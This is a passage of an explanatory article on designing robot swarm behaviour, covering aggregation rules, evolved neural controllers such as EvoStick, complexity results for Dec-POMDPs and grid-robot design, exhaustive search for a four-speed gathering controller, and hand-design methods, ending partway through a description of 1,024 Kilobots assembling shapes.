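# Designing the behaviour of robot groups: the limits of hand-written rules and the evidence for evolved neural controllers

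## Robot groups, local rules and evolved neural controllers

A robot swarm is a group of robots that act on local sensing and communication, with no central controller. It is one kind of physical multi-agent system, which is any set of machines that share a space and each run their own program. A warehouse fleet that takes its routes from a central server is a physical multi-agent system but not a swarm. *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics* (2023), a review of the field, adds that the robots must be simple relative to the task and that no job can depend on one particular robot. Engineers want swarms because they should keep working when some robots fail and should work at many sizes. Proposed uses include space exploration, search after disasters and farming, but as of that review nobody had used a swarm outside research.

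A robot group's collective behaviour is what it does as a whole, such as gathering in one place or covering an area. In *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call collective behaviour "emergent" when it is coherent at the scale of the group although each robot has only local perception, limited communication and simple decision rules. No robot has a plan for the whole group. Each runs a controller, a program that turns the robot's sensor readings into motor commands, and the collective behaviour results from all the controllers running at once.

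### What bodies add

Unlike copies of a program, robots of the same design may differ from one another, and messages between them can arrive corrupted. Much of the laboratory work uses the e-puck, a two-wheeled robot 7 cm across, whose infrared sensors detect obstacles up to about one body's width away. The sensor readings are noisy, wheels slip, and robots run into each other. Hasselmann, Ligot and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical assessment and comparison of neuro-evolutionary methods for the automatic off-line design*, found that real e-pucks bunched up against the walls more than simulated ones did, probably because simulated robots slide past one another where real ones stick.

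Robots in a group also have only partial sensing, which *A model-based framework for learning transparent swarm behaviors* (Coppola, Guo and colleagues, 2021) describes formally. Let $F_g(t)$ be the score of the whole group at time $t$. Each robot's sensors can distinguish only a short list of local states, such as how many neighbours are in range, and no robot measures $F_g$, so a robot can help to form a pattern that it cannot detect.

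Robots of the same design also behave differently from one another. Raoufi, Romanczuk and Hamann (2023), in *Individuality in Swarm Robots with the Case Study of Kilobots*, programmed Kilobots, small cheap robots built for experiments with large groups, to drive in a straight line, and filmed them. Each robot had its own persistent tendency to veer left or right. The usual model treats such errors as noise and draws every robot's turning rate from the same bell curve, centred near zero. The data fitted better when each robot $i$ had its own curve, with mean $\mu_i$ and spread $\sigma_i$.

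The difference matters because noise partly cancels out over time, while bias keeps accumulating. Suppose a robot makes a random steering error of about one degree every second. After three minutes, the errors typically add up to about 13 degrees. A robot that always veers left by one degree per second will by then face back the way it came. Calibration helps only for a while, because robots that drove straight at the start of the experiments stopped doing so as the runs went on. The same program also suits some bodies better than others. When Raoufi and colleagues gave the Kilobots a light-seeking rule that always corrected course by turning right, the robots with a left bias did worst, and some of them drove out of the area.

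### The design problem

The requirements for a robot swarm describe what the group should do, but programmers can only write code for the individual robots because there is no group-level machine to run a program on. The design problem is to find individual controllers that produce the desired collective behaviour.

It is fairly easy to see what a given controller does by copying it into 20 simulated robots and watching, but it is hard to work back from a desired group behaviour to a controller that produces it. Twenty robots make 190 possible pairs, and which pairs meet, and in what order, depends on the starting positions, noise and every earlier meeting. Hasselmann and colleagues write that which robot interacts with which other, and when, "is unknown at design time", meaning before the robots start work.

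Engineers normally handle a complicated system by dividing it into parts and solving each separately, but nobody has made this work in general for robot groups. *Evolving controllers for a homogeneous system of physical robots* (2003), which describes an early experiment with three wheeled robots, abandons divide-and-conquer methods because the parts of its problem depended too strongly on one another. Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, report that no general method exists for breaking a desired group behaviour down into rules for individuals, so designers copy social insects or proceed by trial and error. Jin and colleagues add that hand-written rules, where they do work, usually produce only one behaviour, so a new behaviour needs a new set. Some of this difficulty is inherent, since complexity theorists have proved that general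 versions of the problem are intractable.

### One gathering rule, three outcomes

Gathering in one place is one of the simplest collective behaviours, and the obvious rule for it is that each robot drives at random and stops when it detects neighbours. This rule can be written as a finite-state machine (a controller made of a few named behaviours and conditions for switching between them) with two behaviours, moving and resting. The designer then only has to choose how many neighbours make a robot stop.

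Suppose each of 20 robots stops when it has at least one neighbour within range. The first two robots to meet stop for good, as do the next two somewhere else, and the group ends up stuck in many small clusters. With a threshold of three neighbours, pairs and trios break up again, and a cluster holds only once four robots happen to be within range of one another. This is rare, so the first cluster to form may well have time to collect all the other robots. With a threshold of eight, nine robots would have to converge at the same moment, which practically never happens in a roomy arena, so the robots keep moving.

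Raising one number in the program from one to three to eight takes the group from many clusters to, with luck, a single cluster, and then to none. Nothing in the rule shows at which values these changes happen, because they depend on the size of the arena, the speed of the robots, the range of their sensors and the number of robots.

Published simulations show each of these failures. Coppola and colleagues had a computer choose the probability that a robot should move on for each possible number of neighbours. Under the resulting controller, robots with one to four neighbours never moved, and small clusters formed and stayed. This happened because the robots had only partial sensing. A robot with two neighbours gets the same reading in a cluster of three as on the edge of a cluster of thirty.

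Correll and Martinoli, in *Modeling Self-Organized Aggregation in a Swarm of Miniature Robots*, tried a softer rule, borrowed from measurements on cockroach larvae. Robots in their simulation never stop for good. A resting robot with one neighbour moves on after 49 seconds on average, and one with four or more neighbours after 1,306 seconds, so that large clusters outlast small ones. They ran 12 simulated robots, each 2 cm long, in an arena 1 m across, for three simulated hours at a time, and varied only the distance at which the robots could detect each other. At 12 cm the group tended towards a single cluster. At 7 cm the robots mostly stayed scattered, with exactly the same rule and the same probabilities. Their explanation runs through the chance $p_c$ that a moving robot meets a given other robot in one time step, which is roughly

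$$p_c \approx \frac{v\,w\,T}{A},$$

where $v$ is the robot's speed, $w$ the width it sweeps with its sensors, $T$ the length of the step and $A$ the area of the arena. Below a critical value of $p_c$ clusters lose members faster than they gain them. A programmer who looked only at the controller would not find that value there.

Probabilistic rules can also fail by keeping robots where they are. *On self-organised aggregation dynamics in swarms of robots with informed robots* (2019) uses a rule that makes a robot less likely to leave a site the more neighbours it detects, up to its sensor's limit of 12. Large groups could then split between two sites, with enough robots at each that practically none ever left.

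Group size alone can determine whether a controller works. *Evolving Aggregation Behaviors in a Swarm of Robots*, by Trianni, Groß and colleagues, describes a controller under which pairs of simulated robots soon drifted apart but clusters of three or more held. This rule gathers the whole group when there are five robots, because five robots cannot form two clusters of three. With 10 or 20 robots, it produced several clusters. The ability to scale is therefore a property of a particular controller, not of swarms in general. The evolutionary algorithm that produced this controller had scored it only on groups of five.

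### The argument for learning

Trianni and colleagues gave an early version of the case for letting an algorithm do the designing. The interactions that defeat the programmer are, on this view, something that a search can exploit without understanding them. In steps:

1. A group outcome is easier to score than to derive. An observer can count the robots standing on a patch without any idea of which individual rules brought them there.
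2. A search needs only the score. It proposes controllers, runs the group with each one, and keeps those that did well.
3. So a search can find individual rules that nobody would have written.

The first step is partly a truism and partly an empirical claim. Counting robots is easy, but each new task raises the question of whether the count measures what the designer wanted. Except where there are proofs of intractability, the difficulty of deriving rules reflects how far designers have got.

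Step two is true by construction, because the algorithm uses nothing else, but this does not guarantee that the search will find a good solution. If every early candidate scores zero, there is no basis for selecting among them. If the score rises along a path to a mediocre solution, the search will end up there. How often these failures happen is an empirical question.

The third step is empirical through and through, and the "so" in it is weaker than it looks: the first two steps make such a discovery possible but do not make it likely. There are good examples, however. Melvin Gauci and co-workers looked for a gathering controller for e-pucks that had a single sensor, which registers only whether another robot is in the line of sight. Four numbers define such a controller, a speed for each wheel with a robot in view and a speed for each wheel without. According to *Automatic Design of Robot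 Swarms*, a review of work up to 2016, this left 194,481 possible controllers, few enough to try them all in simulation. The winner appears in *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* (2021). With no robot in view, drive round a circle of radius 14.45 cm. With a robot in view, spin on the spot. Nothing in this rule steers one robot towards another, and yet almost all of the 40 physical e-pucks that ran it ended up in one cluster. It is hard to imagine anyone writing it down unprompted. (It is not flawless: the 2021 analysis found arrangements from which the robots never gather.)

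Evolutionary searches have produced similar surprises. *Evolving Collective Behavior in Self-Organizing Particle Systems* (2024) reports a search for local rules in an abstract model of very simple moving particles. Some of the rules it found outperformed algorithms theorists had designed for the same model. Montes-Gonzalez (2026), in *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, evolved controllers for two simulated e-pucks that had to find a feeding zone they could detect only by driving over it. Each robot could send a one-bit signal, and the score counted only time spent over the food. Three runs reached similar scores in different ways. In one, the signal came to refer to the food. In another, a robot signalled constantly, like a beacon, and in the third, the robots did not use the signal.

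However, Gomes and colleagues judged in 2013 that evolutionary methods had succeeded only on relatively simple robot tasks. An evolutionary search can also arrive at the obvious rule that anyone would have written by hand. Coppola and colleagues also ran a standard evolutionary algorithm on their gathering task, with 200 simulated seconds per trial, and it too produced small clusters that formed quickly.

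The claim that a search finds controllers "nobody would have written" is hard to test. A testable version is that it finds controllers that do better than the ones people write. For physical robots, the argument also needs a fourth step, usually left out, which is that a controller that scored well during the search will do well on the robots. Because the search normally runs in simulation, this step depends on the reality gap, meaning the difference between simulation and the real world and the loss of performance it causes.

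The three steps of the argument are not specific to evolution. Gauci's group tried every candidate instead. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several agents' controllers together by trial and error on a reward signal, fits them equally well, although it requires working out which robot's actions earned the reward. An evolutionary algorithm avoids that problem by scoring the whole group's controller as a unit.

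### EvoStick, a basic evolutionary method

Neuroevolution sets a neural network's weights, and sometimes its structure, by repeated selection and random variation. An evolved neural controller is a network produced this way that drives a robot. The simplest version in swarm robotics is EvoStick, which researchers use as a benchmark for other methods. This description follows Hasselmann and colleagues, who worked with groups of 20 e-pucks.

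The network has 25 inputs. Eight come from the proximity sensors, eight from the light sensors and three from the ground sensors, which detect whether the floor is black, grey or white. One input gives the number of neighbours within communication range. Four more describe where those neighbours are. The robot adds up one vector per neighbour, longer for nearer neighbours, and each of the four inputs gives the component of the sum along one of four diagonal directions. The last input is a bias, a constant that lets the robot move even when all its sensors read zero.

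The two outputs are the speeds of the left and right wheels. Each of the 25 inputs connects directly to both outputs, which makes 50 connections. Each connection has a weight between −5 and 5, and each wheel's speed depends on the weighted sum of the inputs. For instance, a negative weight from a right-hand proximity sensor to the left wheel slows that wheel when something is close on the right, so the robot turns away from it. The network has no memory, so the same readings always give the same wheel speeds, apart from noise.

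Those 50 numbers are all that the search has to find, but they're far too many for Gauci's method of trying everything. Even with only three allowed values per weight there would be about 7 × 10²³ networks. EvoStick goes about it as follows:

1. Generate 100 candidate networks at random.
2. For each candidate, copy the network into all the simulated robots, run the task and record the group's score.
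3. Keep the best 20 candidates unchanged.
4. Make random changes to copies of those 20 to produce 80 new candidates, which brings the total back to 100.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the budget of simulation runs is spent.

Hasselmann and colleagues allowed 200,000 simulation runs per design. Because a score depends partly on luck, designers usually test each candidate several times from different starting positions. *Automatic Design of Robot Swarms* gives ten as the most common number of tests, which would allow 200 generations within that budget. The algorithm never works out why a network did well or which of the 50 weights contributed to its score.

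### A score for gathering

Everything that EvoStick learns about the task comes through the fitness function, the formula that scores a candidate controller by how well the group did the task. One of the five tasks in the same experiments, XOR-AGGREGATION, is a gathering task with a choice in it. The arena is about two and a half metres across and has two black patches on its floor, and the 20 robots must all collect on one of them, no matter which. The score is

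$$F = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N} I_i(t),$$

with $N = 20$ robots and a run of $T = 180$ seconds. $I_i(t)$ is 1 if robot $i$ is at time $t$ on the patch that holds the majority of the robots, and 0 otherwise. Take a moment with 12 robots on one black patch, 5 on the other and 3 wandering about. That moment adds 12. The five robots on the wrong patch count for no more than the three wanderers do.

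If the formula counts once per second, the highest possible score is 20 × 180 = 3,600, which no group can reach because the robots need time to get to the patch. Summing over the whole run rewards groups that gather early and gives partial credit. A network that makes robots cross a patch occasionally scores a little more than one that drives them into a wall, so selection can favour better networks from the first generation. The formula has no terms for neighbours, thresholds, wheels or sensors, and the search alone determines how the robots settle on one patch.

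More elaborate methods keep this scheme but change how they generate new candidates. NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies) starts from small networks and adds neurons and connections, evolving the structure along with the weights. CMA-ES (Covariance Matrix Adaptation Evolution Strategy) samples sets of weights from a probability distribution, which it adjusts after each generation to favour regions where good candidates have appeared. Both remain in use. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) keeps the structure of its network fixed, on the grounds that evolving it enlarges the search and requires a good deal of computation.

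### Where evolution runs, and whose controller it is

Off-line design methods such as EvoStick produce the controller before deployment, usually in simulation. Simulated runs are faster than real ones, and a bad candidate can't damage anything. The alternative is embodied evolution, in which the robots themselves run the evolutionary algorithm while they operate. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (2017) reviews this work. The robots adapt to their actual surroundings, including features that no designer foresaw, but the search must run on their own computers and in real time, and a bad candidate can do damage.

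This choice also largely settles whether all the robots run the same controller. Off-line methods usually put identical copies into every robot, which suits a score given to the whole group and lets any robot replace any other. Robots with identical controllers can still behave differently because they receive different sensor readings. Montes-Gonzalez's two robots share one set of evolved weights, but they start with different values of two internal variables, labelled fear and hunger, and their networks have memory, so they can come to act quite differently. Physical robots also have individual biases, so the same controller behaves slightly differently in each one.

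In embodied evolution the controllers normally differ, because each robot tests its own candidates and passes the good ones to robots it meets, though the group may later converge on one network. Each robot must also work out its own score from what its sensors can detect. This rules out XOR-AGGREGATION as a goal, because a robot on one patch cannot count the robots on the other. Designers instead use scores that each robot can compute locally. In *Evolved Collectives Combine Complex Internal Representations with Simple Outputs* (2026), simulated agents with small networks evolve as they move, and each agent's score is its average closeness to a fixed number $\kappa$ of nearest neighbours. Any agent that can detect its neighbours can compute this, but it does not necessarily reward gathering in one place, since a group split into several tight clusters of $\kappa + 1$ agents can score as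 well as a group that has come together.

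## What complexity theory proves about designing robot groups

EvoStick runs a fixed number of simulations and returns the best controller it finds, which may be far from the best that exists. Complexity theorists instead study how fast computing time must grow with the size of a design problem if a method is to give the right answer every time. Their lower bounds apply to all methods, including those not yet invented. Proving a lower bound requires an exact problem statement, and for groups the usual one is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP).

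### The Dec-POMDP and its policies

A Dec-POMDP describes a group that acts in steps, in which each agent observes only part of the world and the whole group shares one score. The definition that follows is the two-agent version from Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*. It consists of:

- a finite set $S$ of world states, one of which is the start
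- a set of actions for each agent, $A_1$ and $A_2$
- the probability $P(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)$ that the world moves from state $s$ to $s'$ when the agents take actions $a_1$ and $a_2$
- a reward $R(s, a_1, a_2, s')$ for the group as a whole
- a set of possible observations for each agent, $\Omega_1$ and $\Omega_2$, and the probability of each pair of observations after each move
- a number of steps $T$, the horizon, and a threshold $K$.

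In XOR-AGGREGATION, a state would be the positions and headings of all 20 robots, an action a pair of wheel speeds, an observation one robot's sensor readings, and the reward at each step the number of robots on the fuller patch. (The real quantities are continuous, so a designer would have to round them to finitely many values.)

An agent's policy assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent could have made so far. A joint policy consists of one policy per agent, and each agent's action can depend only on its own observations. The decision problem is whether some joint policy has an expected total reward of at least $K$. Finding the best joint policy is at least as hard as answering this yes-or-no question.

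The number of policies grows very quickly. Take an agent with 2 possible observations, 3 actions and 3 steps. It acts once before it has observed anything, once after one observation and once after two, so it can have 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 different histories. Each history needs one of 3 actions, which makes $3^7 = 2{,}187$ policies, and a pair of agents has $2{,}187^2$, or about 4.8 million, joint policies. With 5 steps there are 31 histories and $3^{31}$ policies per agent, and a pair has about $3.8 \times 10^{29}$. A computer that evaluated a billion pairs per second would finish the three-step problem in 5 milliseconds and the five-step problem in about 12 trillion years. In general one agent has

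$$|A|^{(|\Omega|^T - 1)/(|\Omega| - 1)}$$

policies, so the exponent itself grows exponentially with the number of steps.

If both agents have the same policy, as is usual in off-line swarm design, the number of policies is no longer squared, but it still grows with $T$. Removing memory reduces the number far more, because an agent that reacts only to its latest observation has $3^2 = 9$ policies here, however long the run. EvoStick's networks have no memory either, so EvoStick searches only a small part of the policy space that the Dec-POMDP allows.

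A problem can have many candidate solutions and still be easy to solve. A road map contains astronomically many routes, but a navigation program finds the shortest one quickly because it can rule out most of them without examining them. The difficulty of designing joint policies depends on whether a similar shortcut exists for them.

### Two agents against one

Bernstein and colleagues proved that in general it does not. Their result uses a few standard classes of problems. P contains the problems a computer can solve in time bounded by a polynomial in the length of the problem's description. PSPACE contains those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. NEXP contains those whose proposed solutions it can check in exponential time, where a solution may be exponentially long. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be efficiently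 translated into it, so it is among the hardest in the class.

The decision problem is P-complete for a single agent that always observes the full state, and PSPACE-complete for a single agent with partial observations. For two or more agents it is NEXP-complete, even when their combined observations reveal the whole state. All three results assume fewer steps than states, a condition that any realistic swarm meets. Since P and NEXP are provably different, no polynomial-time method can solve the problem for two or more agents.

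A single agent with partial observations can summarise its history as a probability for each state of the world and plan from that. The complexity jumps with two agents because the right action for one also depends on what the other is about to do, which depends on observations the first never receives. The designer must therefore choose both agents' tables of actions before the run starts, so that they work together for every pair of histories that could occur.

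The proof turns this into a puzzle about tiles. The puzzle gives a board of $n \times n$ squares, some types of tile, and a list of which types may lie side by side or one above the other. It also requires one particular type in the corner. Can someone fill the board? The description writes $n$ in binary, so a board with 1,024 squares on a side takes 11 digits to specify although it has more than a million squares. The tiling problem is NEXP-complete, and Bernstein and colleagues showed how to translate any instance of it into a Dec-POMDP of modest size:

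1. The process draws a random square for each agent and transmits its address bit by bit. Neither agent observes the other's square.
2. Each agent names a tile type for its own square.
3. Each agent repeats its address bit by bit, while the process works out whether the two squares are identical, adjacent or neither.
4. The process gives a negative reward if the two tiles break a rule, for instance if the squares are adjacent and the types may not touch.

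Storing the full addresses to check the repeated addresses in step 3 would require exponentially many states. So before step 1 the process picks one bit position in each address at random and stores only that bit. An agent cannot observe which of its own bits the process will check, so any false repetition risks a negative reward.

No reward in this process is ever positive, so with the threshold $K$ at zero, the answer is yes only if the agents never break a rule. For that, both policies must encode the same correct tiling of the whole board. For the board with a million squares, the run lasts just 44 steps and each agent names only one tile, but the policies must fix the tiles for all million squares in advance.

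### Easier cases, and why swarms mostly fall outside them

Some versions of the problem are much easier. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, sorted them by the conditions that hold, starting from a group whose observations together determine the state:

| Further condition | Complexity |
|---|---|
| None | NEXP-complete |
| The group only has to reach a goal state | NEXP-complete |
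| No agent's moves or observations affect another's | NP-complete |
| As in the row above, with a single goal and equal cost for every action | P-complete |
| Free, constant communication that gives every agent the full state | P-complete |

NP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. The fourth row covers two planetary rovers that have to meet at their lander. Each can plan its own shortest route without considering the other, and the two routes together are optimal.

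Robot swarms do not meet the condition that the third and fourth rows depend on, because robots block and push each other, and in most gathering rules each robot acts on the number of neighbours it senses. The last row describes a group with complete information, which is close to central control, and a swarm has no central control. Goldman and Zilberstein found that when sending messages carries a penalty, the worst case is as hard as with no messages. They also report a proof by Rabinovich and co-workers that even approximating the best joint policy remains in the same complexity class, so accepting a slightly worse solution does not generally avoid the difficulty.

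### Robots on a grid

Dec-POMDP policies can use everything a robot has observed, but real swarm robots are usually much simpler. In *Exploring Algorithmic Options for the Efficient Design and Reconfiguration of Reactive Robot Swarms*, Wareham tested whether simpler robots are easier to design, using a deliberately minimal model. Robots without memory move between the squares of a known, unchanging map, all at the same time and without errors. Each robot detects the types of nearby squares and the presence of other robots. If two robots try to enter the same square, the task fails.

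Even predicting what a given swarm will do by simulating it can take a very long time in this model. A single robot's next move depends only on the square it occupies, so on a map of 120 squares it either reaches its target within 120 steps or revisits a square and loops forever. A swarm's next move depends on the whole arrangement of robots, so it can go much longer without repeating itself. Wareham constructed a swarm of $2n + 1$ robots that works as a binary counter with $n$ digits and reaches its target arrangement only when it has counted to the end. On a map of 24 by 5 squares, 41 such robots need more than a million steps.

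Wareham then considered only swarms whose success or failure becomes clear within a polynomial number of steps. The design problem for these swarms is to choose robots from a library, and starting squares for them, so that the swarm reaches a target arrangement. This problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP, so no polynomial-time method solves it for all inputs unless P equals NP. Most theorists doubt that P equals NP, but nobody has settled the question.

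One of the proofs uses identical robots with a trivial controller, and all the difficulty is in choosing where to place them. It starts from the NP-hard problem of choosing $k$ nodes in a network so that every node is either chosen or linked to a chosen one. The map has one column per node, and each row stands for one node and marks the columns of that node and its neighbours. A robot moves up if the square ahead has a mark or if another robot is already in the row above. The swarm therefore climbs to the next row whenever at least one robot is in a column marked there, and it reaches the top only if the $k$ starting columns solve the problem.

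Restricting one thing at a time rarely makes the problem tractable. It remains intractable even when the swarm, starting area and target area are all small and each robot has three layers of rules and detects nothing more than two squares away, as long as the library and the number of square types can grow. It becomes tractable when the library and the starting area are both small. With 5 kinds of robot and 6 starting squares, each square is empty or holds one of the 5 kinds, so there are at most $6^6 = 46{,}656$ swarms to try, however large the map. With 30 starting squares there would be about $2 \times 10^{23}$. The problem is also tractable when there are few square types, the sensing range is short and the starting area is small. Wareham's algorithms for these cases search exhaustively. He calls their running times "(to be blunt, ludicrously) impractical" and hopes later work will improve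 on them.

In this model, altering a given robot's rules so that it reaches a target is NP-hard even when the swarm has only one robot.

In *Swarm Control for Distributed Construction*, Wareham, de Haan and colleagues (2020) studied robots that build a structure on a grid from fixed starting positions. If every robot runs the same program, chosen from a list before the start, a working program can be found in polynomial time by simulating each program on the list. If robots may run different programs, the problem is intractable even with only two programs to choose from. With two programs and 20 robots, there are 2 ways to give every robot the same program and 1,048,576 ways to assign the programs freely.

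This result seems to help with identical controllers only when somebody has already written the list of controllers to choose from. *Environmental Sensing Options for Robot Teams* (Wareham and Vardy, 2022) considers a team that shares one finite-state machine, which the designer must assemble from a library of possible transitions. That problem is intractable again, because the transitions combine into far too many machines to list. Likewise, all the robots share an evolved neural controller, but nobody can list every setting of its 50 weights.

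### What follows for evolution, and what does not

Hardness results of this kind apply to learning algorithms as well as to human designers. Wareham explicitly concluded that, assuming the usual conjectures, no current method, including evolutionary ones, can guarantee both speed and correctness on every input. The theorems therefore support the claim that design is hard, but not the claim that evolution does it better than people do, which needs experiments to test.

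The proofs also don't show that evolution fails. EvoStick offers no guarantees, so theorems about guarantees don't apply to it. The proofs are also worst-case results about an unlimited family of problems, which means that any fast method will fail on some of them as they grow. They construct these hard problems by encoding tilings and network puzzles into the robots' world, and nobody has shown that gathering on a black patch is one of them. Strictly speaking, the theory doesn't cover a single task with 20 e-pucks in one arena, because it concerns how computing time grows with problem size. Wareham wrote much the same about his own results: the methods in use may already exploit some restriction that makes their problems easy, although it would be risky not to know which.

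Wareham and colleagues narrowed this gap a little. They proved, assuming standard conjectures, that no polynomial-time method can be right on all but a small number of inputs, or right with high probability. But these results concern how many of the model's inputs a method gets right, and the tasks engineers face are not a random sample of those inputs.

The grid is the other weak point. Wareham argues that the model is a special case of more realistic ones, so any problem that is intractable on the grid stays intractable when robots may also have memory, noise or communication. This holds for a method meant to handle every case, including the noiseless grid. It is less convincing for physical robots, which always have noise and never move in perfect step. Noise could make a problem harder, or it could disrupt the precise arrangements on which the proofs depend. Wareham also warns that the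 positive results are more fragile than the intractability results, since a small change to the world or the robots can invalidate a fast algorithm.

In practice, every designer gives up something, usually generality. Human designers copy known rules, and EvoStick considers only memoryless neural networks with one fixed architecture. Narrowing the design space makes the search feasible, and in an extreme case a computer can try every design. It also helps with the reality gap.

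### Four numbers, searched completely

The search for a gathering controller with one binary sensor and four wheel speeds is that extreme case. Gauci, Chen and colleagues, in *Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*, allowed 21 values for each speed, from full speed backwards to full speed forwards, and ran every one of the resulting controllers in 100 simulations of 10 robots for 180 seconds. That makes over 19 million runs, about a hundred times what Hasselmann and colleagues allowed EvoStick. The score was

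$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} t\,u(t),$$

where $u(t)$ measures how widely the robots are spread around their common centre at time step $t$. Lower is better, and the factor $t$ makes late spread count for more than early spread.

The best controller was $(-0.7, -1, 1, -1)$, where the first pair of wheel speeds drives the robot backwards around a circle and the second pair makes it spin. In the search, driving straight towards a detected robot, probably most people's first idea, did worse. Gauci and colleagues remark that this illustrates how hard such controllers are to design by hand.

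With so few parts, the controller also allows some proof. Suppose one robot runs it while another stands still, and let $d$ be the distance from the centre of the first robot's circle to the second robot. Each time the second robot comes into view, the first spins until it loses it again, and this swings the centre of its circle closer. The new distance $d'$ satisfies

$$d'^2 = d^2 - 4Rr,$$

where $R$ is the radius of the circle, 14.45 cm, and $r$ the radius of the stationary robot, 3.7 cm. So $d^2$ falls by about 214 cm² per circuit. From 50 cm, ten circuits are enough to bring the robots together, and at 8.4 seconds each this takes at most 84 seconds.

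Gauci and colleagues published a proof that two moving robots always meet, but Steinberg and Solovey (2025) found a gap in it in *Impossibility of Self-Organized Aggregation without Computation*. The robots can drive round opposite sides of the same circle without ever seeing each other. In simulations from 10,000 random starts, 4.24% of pairs failed to meet. Making the circle slightly smaller than the robot itself removed all the failures, though without a proof that it always works. Steinberg and Solovey did prove that a different controller, in which each robot spins when it sees nothing and otherwise drives straight ahead, always brings two robots together. This obvious approach had scored badly with ten robots.

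They also proved that no controller of this type gathers every group from every starting position. Each of a controller's two wheel-speed pairs produces one of six kinds of movement, which gives 36 combinations, and for each combination they found a start from which some group never gathers. *Deadlock and Noise in Self-Organized Aggregation Without Computation* had already described the simplest such start for Gauci's controller, in which the robots are placed in pairs, back to back, with no other robot in view. Each robot tries to reverse but is blocked by its partner, so none of them ever moves. If the number of robots is even and at least four, and the area is large enough, a random start has a probability above zero of leading to such a deadlock.

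The proofs assume perfect motion, which real robots lack. On physical e-pucks, slipping wheels and collisions free the blocked pairs. But when Steinberg and Solovey simulated the tighter-circle controller with rings of robots around one trapped in the middle, some runs still failed with noise and slippage added.

Gauci and colleagues tested their controller on 40 e-pucks in an arena of 4 by 2.25 m. Each robot used a single column of pixels from its camera as the binary sensor, with a range of about 1.5 m. In 27 of 30 trials, all 40 robots formed one cluster within 15 minutes. Two trials left out a single robot, and one ended with clusters of 25 and 15, which merged about three minutes after the robots were restarted. On average, the largest cluster contained 98.6% of the robots. In simulation, the controller also gathered groups of up to 1,000 in all 100 runs at each size, even though the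 search had scored it only on groups of 10. The controller rarely failed in these tests, although it provably fails from some starting positions.

Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical as sensor readings are added. According to *Turing learning* (2016), a memoryless robot whose sensor has $n$ readings needs $2n$ wheel speeds. Adding a third reading, for objects that the robots should push together, raises the number of speeds from four to six. With 21 possible values for each speed, there would be about 86 million controllers, or 8.6 billion runs at 100 per controller. For that task, Gauci, Chen and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm in *Clustering Objects with Robots That Do Not Compute* and validated the result with 5 e-pucks and 20 cylinders.

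## Hand-written controllers and their tests against automatic design

People write most swarm controllers by hand. The designer programs a rule for one robot, copies it into a simulated group, watches the group, changes the rule and runs the simulation again. According to *Recent trends in robot learning and evolution for swarm robotics*, this often works reasonably well, but the result depends on the designer's skill, and there is no guarantee of a satisfactory controller within any given time. Zhu, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organizing nervous systems for robot swarms*, write that even experienced researchers often need many attempts to get a slightly new behaviour, and that combining two finished behaviours is also difficult.

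### Calculating the rule from the goal

Some researchers have tried to calculate the individual rule instead of guessing it. One approach uses rate equations, which track how many robots are in each state and ignore everything else about them. Suppose $R$ of $N$ robots are resting, each wandering robot stops at rate $a$, and each resting robot sets off again at rate $b$. Then

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = a(N-R) - bR,$$

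and the group settles at $R = Na/(a+b)$. A designer who wants 15 of 20 robots to be resting can see at once that $a$ must be three times $b$, and can set the robots' chance of moving on to match. The calculation runs backwards from the group to the individual, but only because the equation leaves so much out. One cluster of fifteen robots and five clusters of three both count as $R = 15$. The equation also treats the rates as constant, although in practice a wandering robot finds a large cluster more easily than a small one.

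Methods like this have worked on a small scale. Francesca, Brambilla and colleagues (2015), in *AutoMoDe-Chocolate*, list experiments in which researchers used rate equations to design robot behaviours for gathering objects into clusters, with up to ten Kheperas (an older two-wheeled laboratory robot), and for a stick-pulling task, with up to six.

Artificial potentials suit tasks defined by where the robots should be. The designer writes a function $V(x)$ that is lowest at the positions $x$ where the robots should end up, and each robot drives downhill, in the direction $-\nabla V(x)$. A further term that rises steeply at short distances keeps the robots from colliding. Researchers have proved, and shown in simulation, that such controllers bring robots onto a chosen orbit. A related method that adds random motion to the equations ran on eight e-puck robots. The method requires that a robot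 can sense which way is downhill and that the task can be described in terms of positions.

Supervisory control theory describes a robot as a machine that changes state when events happen. The designer lists the events, marks those the robot cannot prevent (such as the arrival of a neighbour), and specifies which sequences of events are acceptable. An algorithm then computes a controller that blocks only the moves that could lead to an unacceptable sequence. Researchers have used this method to make 26 e-pucks, and in another experiment 42 Kilobots, sort themselves into separate groups.

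In model checking, the designer states the goal as a formal property, for instance that the robots have at least a 90% chance of forming one cluster within ten minutes. The designer then builds a probabilistic model of the group, and a program calculates whether the model has the property. If it does, the designer writes robot code to match the model. This method has produced gathering and foraging controllers for up to 20 e-pucks.

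Unlike trial and error, both methods offer a guarantee, but it applies to the model and holds for the robots only as far as they behave like the model. Francesca and colleagues also note that both methods require a lot of specialist knowledge, and that most of the principled methods rest on strong assumptions made for one kind of task.

### A thousand Kilobots and a picture

The largest success of hand design came in a task where the goal was a picture. In 2014 Radhika Nagpal's group at Harvard got 1,024 Kilobots to assemble themselves into flat shapes. Only a few swarms had exceeded 100 robots by then, according to the Wyss Institute's *A self organizing thousand robot swarm*. A Kilobot shuffles along on two vibrating motors. It can sense how far away its neighbours are, up to about 10 cm, but not in which direction. Every robot had the same program and a copy of the picture, and the assembly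 went as follows:

1. A person placed four seed robots next to a tightly packed crowd of Kilobots, to mark where the shape should start.
2. The seeds sent out a message containing a number, which went up by one each time a robot passed it on. Each robot thus learned roughly how many steps it was from the seeds.
3. Robots that found, by comparing numbers with their neighbours, that they were on the outer edge of the crowd began to move, a few at a time, and crept round the edge towards the seeds.
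4. A robot that came within range of at least three stationary robots with known coordinates, not all in a line, calculated its own coordinates from its distances to them.
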